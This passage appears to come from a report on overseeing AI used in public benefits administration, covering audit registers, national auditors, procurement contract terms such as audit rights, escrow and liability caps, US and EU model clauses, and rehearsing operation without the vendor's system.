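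The researchers described a hypothetical case in which one mistake passes through every safeguard. A database holds an old address, Avola gives the wrong advice, and the caseworker trusts the advice because Avola "implements the law". The claimant complains, but the city treats her complaint as an isolated case. Nobody asks the contractor for a correction, so the next person in her position gets the same result. The city could break this chain by counting the complaints it receives. The study had only eight participants and found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

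Registers may do more good inside a government than outside it. Earlier research that de Troya and colleagues cite found that having to fill in a register made organisations review their systems and risks. Rotterdam's auditors could not tell whom the city's register was for. A register would be much more useful if each entry included the error rate, the number of overrides and appeals, and the date of the last independent test. Ombudsmen and journalists would read these figures, even if few claimants did.

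### National auditors

The editorial in ECA Journal (2026), a magazine published by the EU's auditors, asks who has the reputation and capacity to review what AI produces. National audit offices are good candidates, because they have legal powers to examine agencies and did not choose the systems they would review. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government used, and six failed to meet its basic requirements.

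EUROSAI's audit of 12 countries, published in March 2026, suggests that many governments could not answer such an auditor's questions. Of the countries that responded, 78% reported that AI had raised productivity, but only 44% had any way to evaluate the results of AI projects. Of the six countries that described what they measured, five tracked productivity or workload, two tracked accuracy or other aspects of the model's performance, and one tracked security. These numbers are small, and the countries reported on themselves.

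The audit also found that 56% of the countries that answered relied on outside providers to develop models for their national languages, while 33% combined outside and government work. The auditors advised governments to settle who is responsible for updates, monitoring and documentation before expanding such systems. An agency can settle this easily before it signs a contract, when the vendor still wants its business.

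### What to put in the contract

| Term | What the agency should ask for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Freedom to run its own tests, and access for its auditor to code, error logs and test records | It has nobody who can understand them |
| Notice of model changes | A month's warning, with the old version available until the agency has tested the new one | The vendor has to fix a security flaw the same day |
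| Code held by a third party | A complete copy that the agency can use if the vendor fails or withdraws | Nobody can make the copy work, or an export order forbids its release |
| Data return | Every claim, result and override, in a format that other programs can read | The records don't show which version decided each claim |
| Liability | The vendor pays to redo decisions that its faults spoiled | The contract caps the payment too low |
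| Rehearsed exit | The vendor helps with a yearly test of working without it | The agency rehearses only on a quiet day |

The agency should check the cap on the vendor's liability. If a fault spoils 2% of 200,000 decisions, 4,000 must be redone. At £40 each, that costs £160,000 before any compensation. If the vendor's liability stops at a yearly fee of £100,000, the agency would have to pay the rest. If the vendor deposits its code with a third party, an arrangement known as escrow, the agency should have someone build a working system from the deposit once a year. The maker of a leading language model will probably refuse to deposit its weights, in which case an open-weight model is the practical substitute.

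The US General Services Administration has drafted standard terms for the AI that federal agencies buy. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the March draft set requirements for managing changes to a system and would have overridden vendors' own terms of sale. After companies objected, the agency published a narrower version in June and took comments until 3 August.

The June version of GSA's proposed AI contract clause would bar vendors from training language models on government data (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Vendors would also have to report incidents within 72 hours, according to PubK Group. Duties would extend to developers, hosts and other suppliers that have no direct contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).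 That would be an improvement for an agency that does not know which vendors are behind its product.

The draft's inspection provisions are much weaker, because vendors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. Vendors would pay for a system's removal only if the government ended the contract because they had broken its "unbiased AI principles" and had not fixed the breach after a written warning. That provision would not help an agency whose model had wrongly refused 4,000 claims because it misread medical letters.

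The draft also covers only language models, and it excludes those built into common products such as word processors. It would not cover Mrs Hale's scoring table or a program like MiDAS. It also might not cover an official's use of the assistant in her word processor to summarise Martin's evidence.

A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated voluntary model clauses in March 2025. The clauses follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and oblige the supplier to cooperate with audits by the buyer or its representative. They leave liability and intellectual property to the rest of the contract. The European clauses are therefore the better starting point for inspection, while the American draft is better for protecting data and reaching hidden suppliers. An agency would have to add its own terms on escrow and rehearsing an exit.

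There appears to be no public count of how many agencies have obtained terms like these. The cases that reached court are discouraging because neither Houston's school district nor the Post Office could freely inspect the system it had bought. The American draft also shows how hard bargaining can be. If companies could persuade the US government to retreat, smaller buyers should try to bargain jointly.

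### Rehearsing the exit

The right to leave a vendor is of little use to an agency that has never tried working without that vendor. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to have and test exit plans for the outside technology that supports their critical functions. The law does not cover benefits offices, although people who need money for food cannot wait as long as people who need another bank.

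The agency could switch the program off for one day every three months. About 800 claims arrive on a working day, and its 15 officials, working seven hours each at half an hour a claim, would decide 210 of them. In a real stoppage, the backlog would grow by 590 claims a day and reach about 7,000 after 12 working days, so managers would need to agree beforehand whose claims to decide first, perhaps those of people with no other income. During the one-day shutdown, managers would also find out whether staff can open medical records without the vendor's software and whether anybody still has a current copy of the rules.

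The next morning, the program could process the whole day's claims, so nobody would wait more than one extra day. If the officials had picked their 210 claims at random, the agency could compare their decisions with the program's. Four rehearsals a year would produce 840 blind comparisons, most of the yearly sample the agency needs.
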